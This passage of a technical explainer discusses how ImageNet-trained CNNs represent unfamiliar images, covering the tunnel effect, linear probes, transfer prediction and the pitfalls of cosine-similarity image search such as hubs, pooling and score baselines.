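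The norm's role may also depend on the dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 the direction of the features is often enough to separate the classes, and very large norms mainly add unwarranted confidence. On ImageNet, the norm carries finer information about the image, and removing it completely does harm. Findings about the norm from small datasets therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for ImageNet networks. This matters for detection methods that treat a small norm as a sign of unfamiliarity, but not for cosine similarity searches, which discard the norm.

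### Choosing the default answer

If a network tends to fall back on the optimal constant solution, its designers can try to make that solution cautious. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which the network can abstain. The reward is +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong label, and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore has a positive expected reward only if the label has more than an 80% chance of being right.

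One network learned to predict the reward for every possible choice, including abstention, and the researchers picked the choice with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, choosing the same label for every image would earn an average of

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

The optimal constant solution is thus −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it will abstain. The comparison was a standard classifier trained to name the best choice. Since the best choice in training is always the correct label, this classifier guesses a class by default.

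On CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, both networks earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and earned increasingly more than the standard classifier, which almost never abstained. Kang and colleagues also built a reference method that adjusted the classifier's probabilities using the unfamiliar test data and abstained whenever the top probability was too low. The reward-predicting network came fairly close to its performance without using any of those data.

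The standard classifier was a weak baseline because its training never rewarded abstaining. A fairer comparison would let it abstain whenever its top probability fell below 80%, without any adjustment on unfamiliar data. Kang and colleagues don't claim to have the best method, and the experiment shows that the training loss changes how a network responds to unfamiliar images.

For the default to be cautious, the classes must also be fairly balanced. Suppose 95% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, and the rewards are the same. Answering "healthy" every time would earn an average of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, more than abstaining would. A network that fell back on its optimal constant solution would then classify every unfamiliar scan as healthy.

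## What the features still encode about unfamiliar images

When an ImageNet network gives an unfamiliar image a low-confidence or absurd label, its features may still contain a lot of information about the image. In the two-feature example above, the classifier gave the second feature no weight, but a new classifier trained on the same features could weight it heavily.

How useful features are for a new kind of image depends on whether they contain the relevant information, whether a simple classifier can extract it, and whether images of the same class have similar features without further training. Features can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

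### Containing, reading and grouping

A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can use the information in a network's features. Researchers freeze the network, compute the features of labeled images from a new dataset, and train only a new linear classifier on them. This classifier has the same form as the network's own, but its classes are new, such as species of flower. They then measure its accuracy on held-out images.

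A linear probe can fail even when the features contain the information. Suppose that images of kind A produce the features (0, 0) or (1, 1), and images of kind B produce (0, 1) or (1, 0). The features identify the kind perfectly, but no straight line separates A from B. No linear probe can therefore classify every image correctly, although a small network with a hidden layer could.

A probe can also succeed on features that don't group the images by kind. Suppose the first feature is 2 for kind A and 0 for kind B, and the second is brightness, which ranges from 0 to 20. A probe that uses only the first feature makes no mistakes. But two images of kind A can be 20 apart, while an A and a B of equal brightness are only 2 apart. With a few images of each kind, an image's nearest neighbour will often be of the wrong kind.

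If each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, a later layer can't contain information about the image that an earlier one lacks. Yet the accuracy of a linear probe usually rises through the early layers, because they make the information easier for the probe to use. When accuracy falls in later layers, the information may be gone, or it may only be harder for the probe to use.

### The first transfer experiments

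Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, trained linear classifiers on features from OverFeat, a CNN trained on ImageNet, for other tasks, including recognizing indoor scenes, bird species and flowers. These classifiers generally matched or beat systems that specialists had designed for each task. The result made it normal to reuse a network's late features without retraining the network, but the test images were photographs, so the experiment had little bearing on drawings or scans.

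*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured how well each layer transfers to new classes. The researchers split ImageNet's classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. Then they copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Copying the first two layers barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy fell further as they copied more layers.

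Some of this loss also appeared when the new network learned the same half of the classes as the old one. Specialization couldn't explain the loss in that case, so Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training and that separating them hurt performance. By the seventh layer, specialization accounted for most of the loss. Transfer was also worse when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural things.

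Researchers usually concluded from this work that early layers are general and late layers are specialized. The work did not show how much information about unfamiliar images a specialized layer loses.

### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues proposed that a large classifier divides into two parts. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the training classes linearly separable. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, compress the features without improving classification much.

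Each layer has a probe attached, and the start of the tunnel is defined as the layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy on the training classes. The table shows this layer for two CNNs, VGG-19 with 19 layers and ResNet-34 with 34. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
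| ResNet-34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 can nearly separate the ten classes after little more than a third of its layers. The weights of the remaining layers changed little during training, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reset them to their starting values.

Masarczyk and colleagues measured the compression with the numerical rank, roughly the number of directions in which the features vary noticeably. They computed the singular values of the features' covariance matrix, which measure the variation along each direction, and counted those above a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank fell across the tunnel's layers to about ten, the number of classes. The features of images in the same class drew together into a tight cluster, and the clusters moved apart.

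Ignoring differences within a class helps with the ten training classes but can hurt with any others. If the network has learned to ignore everything that distinguishes one bird from another, the features of two unfamiliar bird species will be nearly the same. When the researchers trained probes on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen, accuracy fell from about the start of the tunnel onward, along with the rank of the features. It also fell on several other photograph datasets, least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

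In a related experiment, VGG-19 learned five CIFAR-10 classes, then forgot much about them when trained on the other five. A new probe on the extractor's features still reached 74.4% accuracy on the first five classes. A new probe on the features after the tunnel reached only 56.1%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Neither experiment shows that the tunnel destroys the information. The numerical rank excludes any direction with less than a thousandth of the largest variation, but small differences along such a direction could still distinguish two species. A probe would need very large weights to use those differences, and the researchers trained their probes for only 30 passes through the data. They also didn't try probes with hidden layers, which could have detected information that a linear probe can't use.

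### Which training choices cause the tunnel

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the networks learned at most a hundred classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the tunnel also appears under more realistic conditions. They trained 64 networks, mostly on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and varied the architecture, image size and training procedure. For each network, they trained probes on the layers using its training data and eight other datasets, for a total of 8,604 probes.

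They also changed the definition, because the original one depends on accuracy on the training classes. In a VGG network with 16 layers before the classifier, trained on 32-pixel images, that accuracy reached 95% of its final value at layer 14. But accuracy on the other datasets had been falling since layer 9. Harun and colleagues therefore compared the last layer before the classifier with the best layer for each new dataset:

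$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{probe accuracy at the last layer}}{\text{probe accuracy at the best layer}}$$

A value of 100 means no tunnel for that dataset, and a value of 50 means the last layer is half as accurate as the best one. Of the 64 networks, 39 averaged below 80 across the eight datasets, which the researchers count as a strong tunnel. Only four averaged 95 or more.

The next table gives probe accuracy for the same VGG network after four kinds of training on ImageNet-100. Augmentation means random crops and mirror images. The flowers belong to 102 species, and the renditions are artworks from ImageNet-R. The best layer's figures are calculated by dividing the last layer's accuracy by the share retained.

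| Training images | Flowers, last layer | Flowers, best layer | Renditions, last layer | Renditions, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels, no augmentation | 15.0% | 54.2% | 8.4% | 18.9% |
| 32 pixels, augmentation | 40.9% | 66.0% | 12.1% | 21.8% |
| 224 pixels, no augmentation | 26.0% | 71.8% | 17.5% | 24.1% |
| 224 pixels, augmentation | 64.1% | 77.0% | 22.6% | 25.8% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy on flowers rises by less than half at the best layer but more than quadruples at the last layer. Most of the last layer's gain therefore comes from the later layers losing less of the information useful for classifying flowers. Even the most poorly trained network had features that could classify over half the flowers, but someone who used only its last layer would have missed them.

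This drop can't be due to the last probe having fewer inputs, because Harun and colleagues averaged every feature map down to a 2 by 2 grid, and the network's last layers have as many channels as any earlier layer.

On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the gap between layers is smaller, but accuracy is much lower at every layer. With the best training, the last layer is nearly as good as any other, yet it classifies fewer than a quarter of the renditions correctly. Avoiding the tunnel therefore doesn't make features learned from photographs good at recognizing artworks. ImageNet-R is the only one of the eight datasets that doesn't consist of ordinary photographs, so the averages mostly describe images of unseen classes.

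Harun and colleagues compared pairs of networks to estimate the effect of each choice on the share of accuracy retained:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding augmentation | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Keeping the feature maps larger in the early layers | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Increasing a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Widening the first filters from 3 to 7 pixels | 76.7% | 66.7% |
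| Using more weights per training image | 87.2% | 62.8% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others because each compares networks that differ in much more than the property in question. The filter width row compares a VGG network with a ResNet-18, and the row for the number of weights compares a VGG network with a ResNet-34.

The number of training classes seemed to matter most. When the researchers kept the total at 10,000 images but divided them among 10, 50 or 100 classes, the tunnel weakened as the number of classes grew. Adding more images per class had little effect. The effect of class count fits the compression explanation, because a network that separates 100 classes has to preserve more differences between images than one that separates 10. Masarczyk and colleagues had also found shorter tunnels with more classes. The variety of domains may matter separately. Yang,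 Kar and colleagues argue that training within a single narrow domain can remove information about the domain itself.

The most relevant test for people who use ImageNet features covered eight existing networks trained on all thousand classes. Averaged over datasets, most had no tunnel. The two ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and one without, had a weak tunnel, which the researchers define as the last layer retaining 90% to 95% of the best layer's accuracy. Switching to the best layer would therefore raise average accuracy by about a tenth at most, though the gain could be larger on a particular kind of image.

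Harun and colleagues also repeated the forgetting experiment with a ResNet-18 that learned 50 ImageNet classes and then 50 others. This time the later layers helped. With 224-pixel images, they recovered 57.2% accuracy on the first 50 classes with the tunnel and 52.5% without it. The tunnel had originally learned those classes, so it could contain useful knowledge about them. The result contradicts the idea that late layers only compress, but it provides little evidence about classes the network has never seen.

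### Do unfamiliar images group together without training?

Training a probe uses labels for the new images to search for any direction that separates them, whereas a similarity search uses no labels and its results depend on which images already lie close together.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested this kind of grouping in two CNNs trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller network whose feature vector has 1,280 numbers. They used 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars as familiar subjects. The unfamiliar subjects, neither of which is an ImageNet class, were microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral patterns. The microscopy images are also out-of-domain because they come from a different instrument.

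For each kind of image $c$, the researchers averaged the features of the 100 reference images and divided the result by its sum. They call this list of proportions $Q_c$ the "blueprint". They divided each test image's features by their sum in the same way to get $P_x$, then measured how far it departs from the blueprint with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x \,\|\, Q_c) = \sum_k P_x(k)\, \ln \frac{P_x(k)}{Q_c(k) + 10^{-8}}$$

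The small constant prevents division by zero. Suppose there are three units and the blueprint is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). An image with features (5, 3, 2) has the same proportions, so its divergence is 0. An image with features (1, 1, 8) has proportions (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and a divergence of about 0.84. Like cosine similarity, this measure ignores the overall strength of the response.

As expected, each familiar image was closest to the blueprint of its own kind, and the blueprints for cats and dogs were more alike than those for cats and cars. The rangoli and microscopy images were much further from their own blueprints, and Ponde and colleagues concluded that the networks represent them less coherently.

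The networks' labels seemed to support this. ResNet-50's most common label covered only 22% of the rangoli images and 15% of the micrographs, and MobileNetV2's covered 14% and 12%. The five most common labels together covered 37% to 63% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 89% to 99% of the cats, dogs and cars.

But the researchers had first merged the labels for cats, dogs and cars into broad groups, so that every dog breed counted as "dog". They describe no such merging for rangoli or microscopy. If a network spread its labels evenly over ImageNet's 118 dog breeds, the top five labels would cover only about 4% of the dog images before merging but could cover all of them afterward. A fair comparison would either leave all the labels separate or also merge those given to the unfamiliar images. For example, if the rangoli labels included "doormat", "prayer rug" and "quilt", they could all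 count as patterned textiles.

The labels the network gave the unfamiliar images were also far from random. For each kind of image, five of the thousand labels covered more than a third of the images, so the network must have responded to something that many images of the same kind share.

Merging labels doesn't affect the KL results, because the researchers calculated those from the features. But the divergence has a different problem, which is that it measures how varied the images are. If the blueprint $Q$ is the plain average of the proportions $P_1, \dots, P_N$, and we ignore the small constant, then

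$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, Q) = H(Q) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(P_i)$$

where $H(P) = -\sum_k P(k) \ln P(k)$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the proportions are spread. The result is 0 if all the images have identical proportions, and it grows as they differ from one another. The actual blueprint gives more weight to images with stronger responses, so the equation holds only approximately, but the conclusion is the same.

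A high divergence could mean that the network represents similar rangoli inconsistently, or that the rangoli themselves are dissimilar. If half the pictures showed dense floral designs in bright powder and half showed thin white lines on a dark floor, a network that represented both styles with perfect consistency would still produce a high average divergence. Comparing rangoli with a familiar class that people judge to be equally varied could separate the two explanations.

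Variety is a less convincing explanation for the micrographs, which came from a single collection of electron-microscope images of particles. Another possible explanation is that these images activate most units only weakly. Dividing by the sum would then magnify small differences in the response, since the measure does not account for the feature norm.

A high divergence within one kind of image also doesn't show that its images fail to group, because grouping depends on how far away other images are. Rangoli could vary a lot and still be much closer to each other than to anything else, so a search for images similar to one rangoli would find others. Ponde and colleagues report divergences between different kinds only for cats, dogs and cars, so their experiment doesn't show whether unfamiliar images group together.

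Ponde and colleagues also used the blueprints to look for changes within one kind of image. Pictures of Turkish roads matched a blueprint of Indian roads less closely than other pictures of Indian roads did, while pictures of standing cats matched a blueprint of sleeping cats about as closely as other pictures of sleeping cats did. The researchers suggest that the networks are sensitive to a road's surroundings but not to a cat's pose, though they call their findings indicative rather than conclusive. The roads came from two datasets and the cats from one, so differences in cameras or image processing could account for some of the contrast.

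### Predicting poor transfer from the training images

If compression harms transfer, it might be possible to tell that a network will transfer badly before collecting any unfamiliar images. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of poor transfer in the features of familiar images.

They treat the feature vectors of each class as a cloud of points and ask how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. To measure this, they project the clouds onto randomly chosen directions and find the smallest number of directions, $N_{\text{crit}}$, at which the clouds remain separable at least half the time. For $P$ classes, they calculate

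$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the images of one class vary, giving more weight to the points that matter for drawing the boundary. The effective radius $R$ is the spread of a cloud relative to its centre. The effective utility $\Psi$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if the network has compressed the clouds without making them much easier to separate.

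Chou and colleagues trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 with many different settings and tested them with linear probes on CIFAR-100. The networks had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 but differed widely on the new classes. Those with a higher effective dimension and utility tended to do better on the new classes, even though a lower dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. This agrees with the tunnel experiments, in which accuracy on new classes fell along with the numerical rank.

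They then applied the finding to 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with older and newer weights. The newer weights always have higher accuracy on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues predicted that whichever version had both the higher dimension and the higher utility would do better on new datasets, and made no prediction if the differences were too small to measure reliably. ResNet-152 is one example:

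| Probe accuracy | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original classifier) | 78.3% | 82.3% |
| Flowers | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| Cars | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| Aircraft | 35.5% | 23.2% |
| Scenes | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Skin lesions | 81.2% | 79.2% |

The older weights had higher dimension (9.48 against 9.14) and utility, and they did better on seven of the nine new datasets. Across all the architectures for which the method made a prediction, it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues report that choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right only 37% of the time.

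The 37% seems to cover all 20 architectures, while the 73% covers only the 14 with a prediction in the results table. On the 126 comparisons behind the 73%, choosing by ImageNet accuracy gives the better version about 32% of the time. Even so, the comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The method chose the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The method beats that rule only because of one network, a Wide ResNet whose newer weights had the higher dimension.

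The comparisons aren't independent either, because eight of the architectures belong to the same RegNet family and many of the newer weights probably share changes in training. The method was right in 80 of 99 comparisons on the 11 CNNs, but in only 12 of 27 on the three transformers. It made no prediction for ResNet-50. Other measures of compression, including the numerical rank, were right between 62% and 76% of the time, so the evidence supports compression in general as a warning sign more than it supports this particular pair of measures.

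The dimension of the features can only predict which set of weights will support better linear probes on new classes, not which images a network will fail on. The prediction didn't extend to images of familiar classes with added noise, fog or other damage, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. A high dimension predicts good transfer only in trained networks, because networks with random weights also have a high dimension but transfer poorly.

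## How similarity search works and what a match can show

A similarity search compares the feature vector of a query image with those of the images in a database and returns the closest matches. It needs no labels or further training. Because a CNN computes features for any image, people can search with a painting, a micrograph or an X-ray as easily as with a photograph. The results are hard to interpret because the top match depends on the database and the method of comparison as well as on what the network learned.

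### From a query to a ranked list

Babenko, Slesarev and colleagues gave an early account of the method in *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval* (2014). They ran photographs through a network much like AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and described each whole image by the activations of a late layer, which they called a neural code. They scaled every code to length 1 and ranked the database images by Euclidean distance from the query's code, which gives the same order as cosine similarity. Searching with these codes found other photographs of the same scene or object about as well as the best hand-designed descriptions of the time, though not better.

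*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with the same general design, using a ResNet-50 trained to recognize altered copies of an image.

1. **Extract.** The network computes its feature maps for every image.
2. **Pool.** Each map becomes a single number, such as its average or its maximum.
3. **Normalise.** The program scales each vector to length 1. Pizzi and colleagues also whiten the vectors, which means rotating and rescaling them so that all directions vary equally across a reference set.
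4. **Index.** The program stores the database vectors in a structure that allows fast searching. In large databases the search is usually approximate, so it can miss the true nearest neighbour.
5. **Rank.** The program computes the query's vector in the same way and sorts the candidates by cosine similarity.

### The layer determines what counts as similar

Babenko and colleagues compared three layers of their network on three image collections. Holidays contains vacation photographs, Oxford has photographs of landmarks in that city, and Kentucky has four photographs of each of 2,550 household objects. For the first two, the score is the mean average precision, which is 1 if every correct image ranks above every wrong one. For Kentucky, it is the average number of correct images among the top four results.

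| Layer | Numbers in the code | Holidays | Oxford | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,216 | 0.690 | 0.389 | 3.09 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.749 | 0.435 | 3.43 |
| 7 | 4,096 | 0.736 | 0.430 | 3.39 |

Layer 6 was best on average but not for every query. In one example layer 5 did better, presumably because it relied on texture, and in another layer 7 did better, presumably because it relied on concepts. The class probabilities did worse than all three layers on the Holidays dataset.

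The gap can be much larger in a deeper network. In *Exploiting Local Features from Deep Networks for Image Retrieval*, Ng, Yang and Davis (2015) found that a fairly early layer of GoogLeNet scored 82.0% on Holidays, compared with 68.5% for the last layer. They explain that a classifier's late layers become too general to distinguish two objects of the same category. A search for a photograph of a particular church may therefore return other churches if it uses a late layer, and the same stonework if it uses an earlier one. Ng and colleagues described each image by how its local features deviate from a hundred typical ones, so their figures don't transfer directly to a search on averaged features.

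Further training also changes which images count as similar. After Babenko and colleagues retrained their network on landmarks, layer 6's retrieval score rose from 0.435 to 0.545 on Oxford but fell from 3.43 to 3.29 on Kentucky's household objects. These collections contain only photographs, so the results don't show which layer is best for drawings or scans. The tunnel experiments give some reason to try an earlier layer, because late layers can lose differences between classes that weren't in the training data.

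### An example with three features

Suppose a network has only three features, which respond to eyes, stripes and fur. The query is a faint striped pattern with feature values (0.1, 0.9, 0), and the database holds two images of zebras and one of a dog.

| Database image | Features | Cosine similarity to query | Euclidean distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|
| First zebra | (1, 8, 3) | 0.94 | 7.8 |
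| Second zebra | (1, 7, 3) | 0.92 | 6.9 |
| Dog | (6, 1, 5) | 0.21 | 7.7 |

The two zebras are only 1 apart, while the pattern is 7.76 from the first zebra, so by Euclidean distance it is far from both. It is slightly closer to the dog, at 7.73, because most of the distance comes from the difference in vector length. Cosine similarity ignores length and scores both zebras well above the dog. But it would give the same scores if all the pattern's features were nine times as strong, so a high score doesn't mean that the network responded strongly to the pattern.

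The pattern has no fur and almost nothing that looks like eyes. It matches the zebras because of its stripes. If the zebras were absent, the dog would rank first with its score of 0.21.

### From "matched" to "the same thing"

People often infer from such a result that the network treats the two images as the same thing. If the query is A and the top result is B, this inference requires several premises:

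1. B is close to A, and not merely closer than everything else in the database.
2. B is not close to a large share of all possible queries.
3. The pooled features preserve whatever makes two images show the same thing.
4. The similarity score is high compared with the scores of unrelated images.
5. Closeness in feature space corresponds to how the network classifies images.
6. Training produced the closeness.

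First place in the ranking establishes none of these.

### Database composition

A search without a threshold always returns the highest-scoring image, however low its score, so the top result depends on what else is in the database. If a striped wallpaper with the features (0, 5, 0) were added to the example, it would rank above the zebras because its cosine similarity to the query is 0.99. We would then no longer conclude from the top result that the network represents the pattern as an animal, even though the query and the network had not changed.

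In practice, many queries have no correct match. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) introduced a copy detection test with a million reference images and 50,000 queries, 40,000 of which were not copies of any reference image. A system has to reject these queries by setting a threshold on the similarity score.

A larger database tends to produce more false matches because it offers more chances for an accidental resemblance. Douze and colleagues give the example of a threshold that finds 6,000 of the 10,000 true copies along with 1,500 false matches, so 80% of the accepted matches are correct. With ten times as many reference images and no additional copies, there would be about 15,000 false matches, and only 29% of the accepted matches would be correct. A match from a collection of a hundred million images is therefore weaker evidence than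 one with the same score from a collection of a thousand.

### Hubs

Some database images appear in the results of many queries. Let $N_k(x)$ be the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Its average over all points is $k$, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, can have far higher values.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and used Euclidean distance to compute $N_5$, the number of times each point appears among the five nearest neighbours of the other points. In 3 dimensions the values were spread almost symmetrically around 5, with a skewness of 0.118. The skewness rose to 2.055 in 20 dimensions and 19.210 in 100, meaning that a small number of points took up a large share of the neighbour lists.

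Hubs arise near the centre of the data. If $\mu$ is the mean of the data and $y$ is a random data point, the average squared distance from a point $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^2 = \|x-\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|y-\mu\|^2$$

The second term is the same for every $x$, so points closer to the mean are closer to the others on average. This is true in any number of dimensions, but Radovanović and colleagues prove that for normally distributed data, the advantage eventually grows with the dimension. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 14.1 from the others, compared with about 13.2 for a point two standard deviations closer to the mean. This small difference matters because the distances vary so little.

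They also found skewed neighbour counts in most of 50 real datasets, which included texts and gene measurements. In clustered data, the hubs tended to lie near the cluster centres. The skewness depended less on how many numbers describe each point than on the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers are needed after removing redundancy. ResNet-50's 2,048 features may have a much lower intrinsic dimension, especially in networks whose late layers compress the features, so the severity of hubs in a particular image database would have to be measured.

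Cosine similarity doesn't generally prevent hubs. It prevented them for normally distributed points because those are centred on zero, so no direction is more central than another. Hubs still appeared when all coordinates lay between 0 and 1. ResNet-50's final features are also never negative, so they may have hubs too.

According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), hubs that arise only because distances are nearly equal need not be meaningfully close to the points they neighbour. When distances are nearly equal, a little noise can also change which point is nearest. An unfamiliar query seems especially likely to return a hub, because the database may contain nothing similar enough to rank above it. Other points never appear as a neighbour of any point, according to *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes software for measuring and reducing hubness.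 A search may therefore fail to return an image because of the image's position in the feature space, even if the image is similar to the query.

*Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) describes one practical use for hubs, which is to speed up searches that move from neighbour to neighbour by providing well-connected shortcuts. According to Radovanović and colleagues, hubs don't arise if a search returns everything within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of neighbours. That requires a meaningful distance threshold, which is difficult to set for other reasons.

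### Layout lost in pooling

Average pooling discards most of the information about where a pattern occurs. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (Xue and Roshan, 2018) illustrates this with pictures divided into quadrants. Two pictures with the same objects in different quadrants get similar features, although their layouts differ.

The features retain some information about layout because each position in a late feature map depends on a large part of the image. For example, a unit that responds to an eye above a muzzle does so wherever that arrangement occurs. But two images can match because both contain fur, grass and a round edge, even if the fur and the edge belong to one animal in the first image and to separate objects in the second.

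The type of pooling also affects whether small details count. Pizzi and colleagues use generalized-mean pooling, which turns the $n$ activations $x_i$ of a feature map into

$$f = \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p} \Big)^{1/p}$$

Generalized-mean pooling with $p = 1$ averages a unit's activations across positions, and as $p$ grows the result approaches the maximum. Suppose a stripe unit has an activation of 8 at one of 49 positions and 0 elsewhere in one image, and an activation of 0.16 at every position in another. Average pooling gives about 0.16 for both, so it doesn't distinguish a small patch of vivid stripes from faint stripes everywhere. With $p = 3$, the usual setting for image search, the pooled values are 2.19 and 0.16. A small patch can then dominate the match, even if a person would barely notice it. Comparing regions of the images separately avoids part of this problem.

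### Scores without a common zero

A cosine similarity of 0.6 would be high for two random vectors. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two such vectors lies between −0.1 and 0.1 about 99.86% of the time, according to *Debiased Orthogonal Boundary-Driven Efficient Noise Mitigation* (2024). Features from a network are not spread out like random vectors, so a similarity of 0.6 between them is not necessarily high.

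Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, computed features for 5,000 everyday photographs with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and compared every possible pair. The lowest cosine similarity was 0.23 and the average was 0.56, so a score of 0.56 is ordinary for two photographs compared with this network.

Non-negative features explain part of this. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. There must be another cause too, because CLIP's image transformer still averaged 0.47 even though its features can be negative. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) suggests that all vectors may have similar values in some dimensions that the network hardly uses, which can raise the scores of unrelated images. In the three-feature example, adding a fourth feature that equals 10 for every image would raise the dog's score from 0.21 to 0.79 and lower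 the first zebra's from 0.94 to 0.81.

The baseline probably also depends on the kind of image. Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that medical images should have even more similar features than everyday photographs because the images are more alike. If so, a score of 0.8 could be unusual for two photographs but routine for two chest X-rays.

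Scores for different queries may not be comparable even within one database. Douze and colleagues therefore subtract each query's similarity to images known not to match it:

$$\hat{s}(q,r) = s(q,r) - \beta\, s(q,t_n)$$

Here $s(q,r)$ is the similarity between the query and a reference image, $t_n$ is the query's $n$-th nearest neighbour in a separate background set, and $\beta$ is a weight. With $\beta = 1$, a query that scores 0.80 with its best match and 0.78 with the background gets a corrected score of 0.02, while one that scores 0.60 and 0.30 gets 0.30. On a test that ranks the matches of all queries together, this correction raised the result of a ResNet-50 system from 16.47 to 36.42 out of 100. The features didn't change, so the low original result was largely due to scores that weren't comparable across queries. According to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*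 (2022), a system that ranks matches well for each query but poorly across all queries has an ineffective correction.

*Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) still uses the correction, but Pizzi and colleagues warn that the correction can hide real matches for images that resemble the background set. The choice of background set also matters for unfamiliar images. If the set contains only photographs, any two sketches may get a high corrected score just because both are sketches.

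### Similarity scores and the network's own decisions

Cosine similarity treats all features equally, but the classifier has a separate weight for each feature and class. Two images whose feature vectors point in nearly the same direction can therefore get different labels if they differ slightly in a feature with a large weight.

The scores also depend on the scale of each feature, which the network's predictions don't determine. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models that recommend items to users. With one common training objective, rescaling the learned features changes the cosine similarities but leaves all predictions the same. One equally good solution gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. With another objective the similarities are unique, but it is unknown whether they are the most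 meaningful ones. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but prove their results only for linear models.

The same rescaling is possible in a CNN's last layer. In the three-feature example, dividing the stripe feature by 10 for every image and multiplying the classifier's stripe weights by 10 leaves all class scores unchanged. But the query becomes (0.1, 0.09, 0), and its cosine similarity is 0.39 to the first zebra and 0.58 to the dog, so the dog is now the better match. Training usually penalizes large weights, which favours some scales over others, but this penalty isn't designed to make the similarities meaningful. Whitening sets the scales based on how much each direction varies in the reference set.

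### What an untrained network finds

Xue and Roshan tested how much of a similarity search works without learned filters. Their network passes each image through a short series of random filters, keeps only the sign of each result, and averages the final map to a single number. It does this with thousands of different filters to produce a feature vector.

One study compared a random network with VGG16 and ResNet-18 on a collection of 10,000 images in which people had ranked the images most similar to eight queries. VGG16 and ResNet-18 had been trained on that collection, excluding the queries. The random network agreed with the human rankings less than VGG16 did but more than ResNet-18 did.

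Another search shows that the random features respond to colour and background. For a photograph of a bird, a trained VGG16 returned almost only birds. The random network returned images with similar colours and backgrounds, and most of them didn't show birds. Birds began to appear after the researchers trained a final layer on top of the random features.

A sensible-looking match is not in itself evidence of learning. An untrained network's random filters still respond differently to blue and green or to smooth and rough areas, and pooling summarizes those responses over the whole image. Such a network might also match a micrograph of pink tissue to a photograph of pink flowers. The bird search is better evidence of learning, because the trained network found a category that the random one mostly missed.

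The comparison with human rankings is weak evidence about ImageNet networks. It used only eight queries, and the trained networks were trained on about 10,000 images instead of more than a million. People may also have ranked images partly by colour and setting, which would favour random features. The random network also had a special design. In the same paper, it classified images more accurately than a ResNet-18 with random filters and a trained final layer.

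A better control for a match found with ResNet-50 is an untrained ResNet-50. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between images in a randomly initialized ResNet, so its raw scores aren't useful for comparison. Small differences between such high scores can still rank images meaningfully, so the comparison should use the matched image's rank in each network.

### Checks that make a match informative

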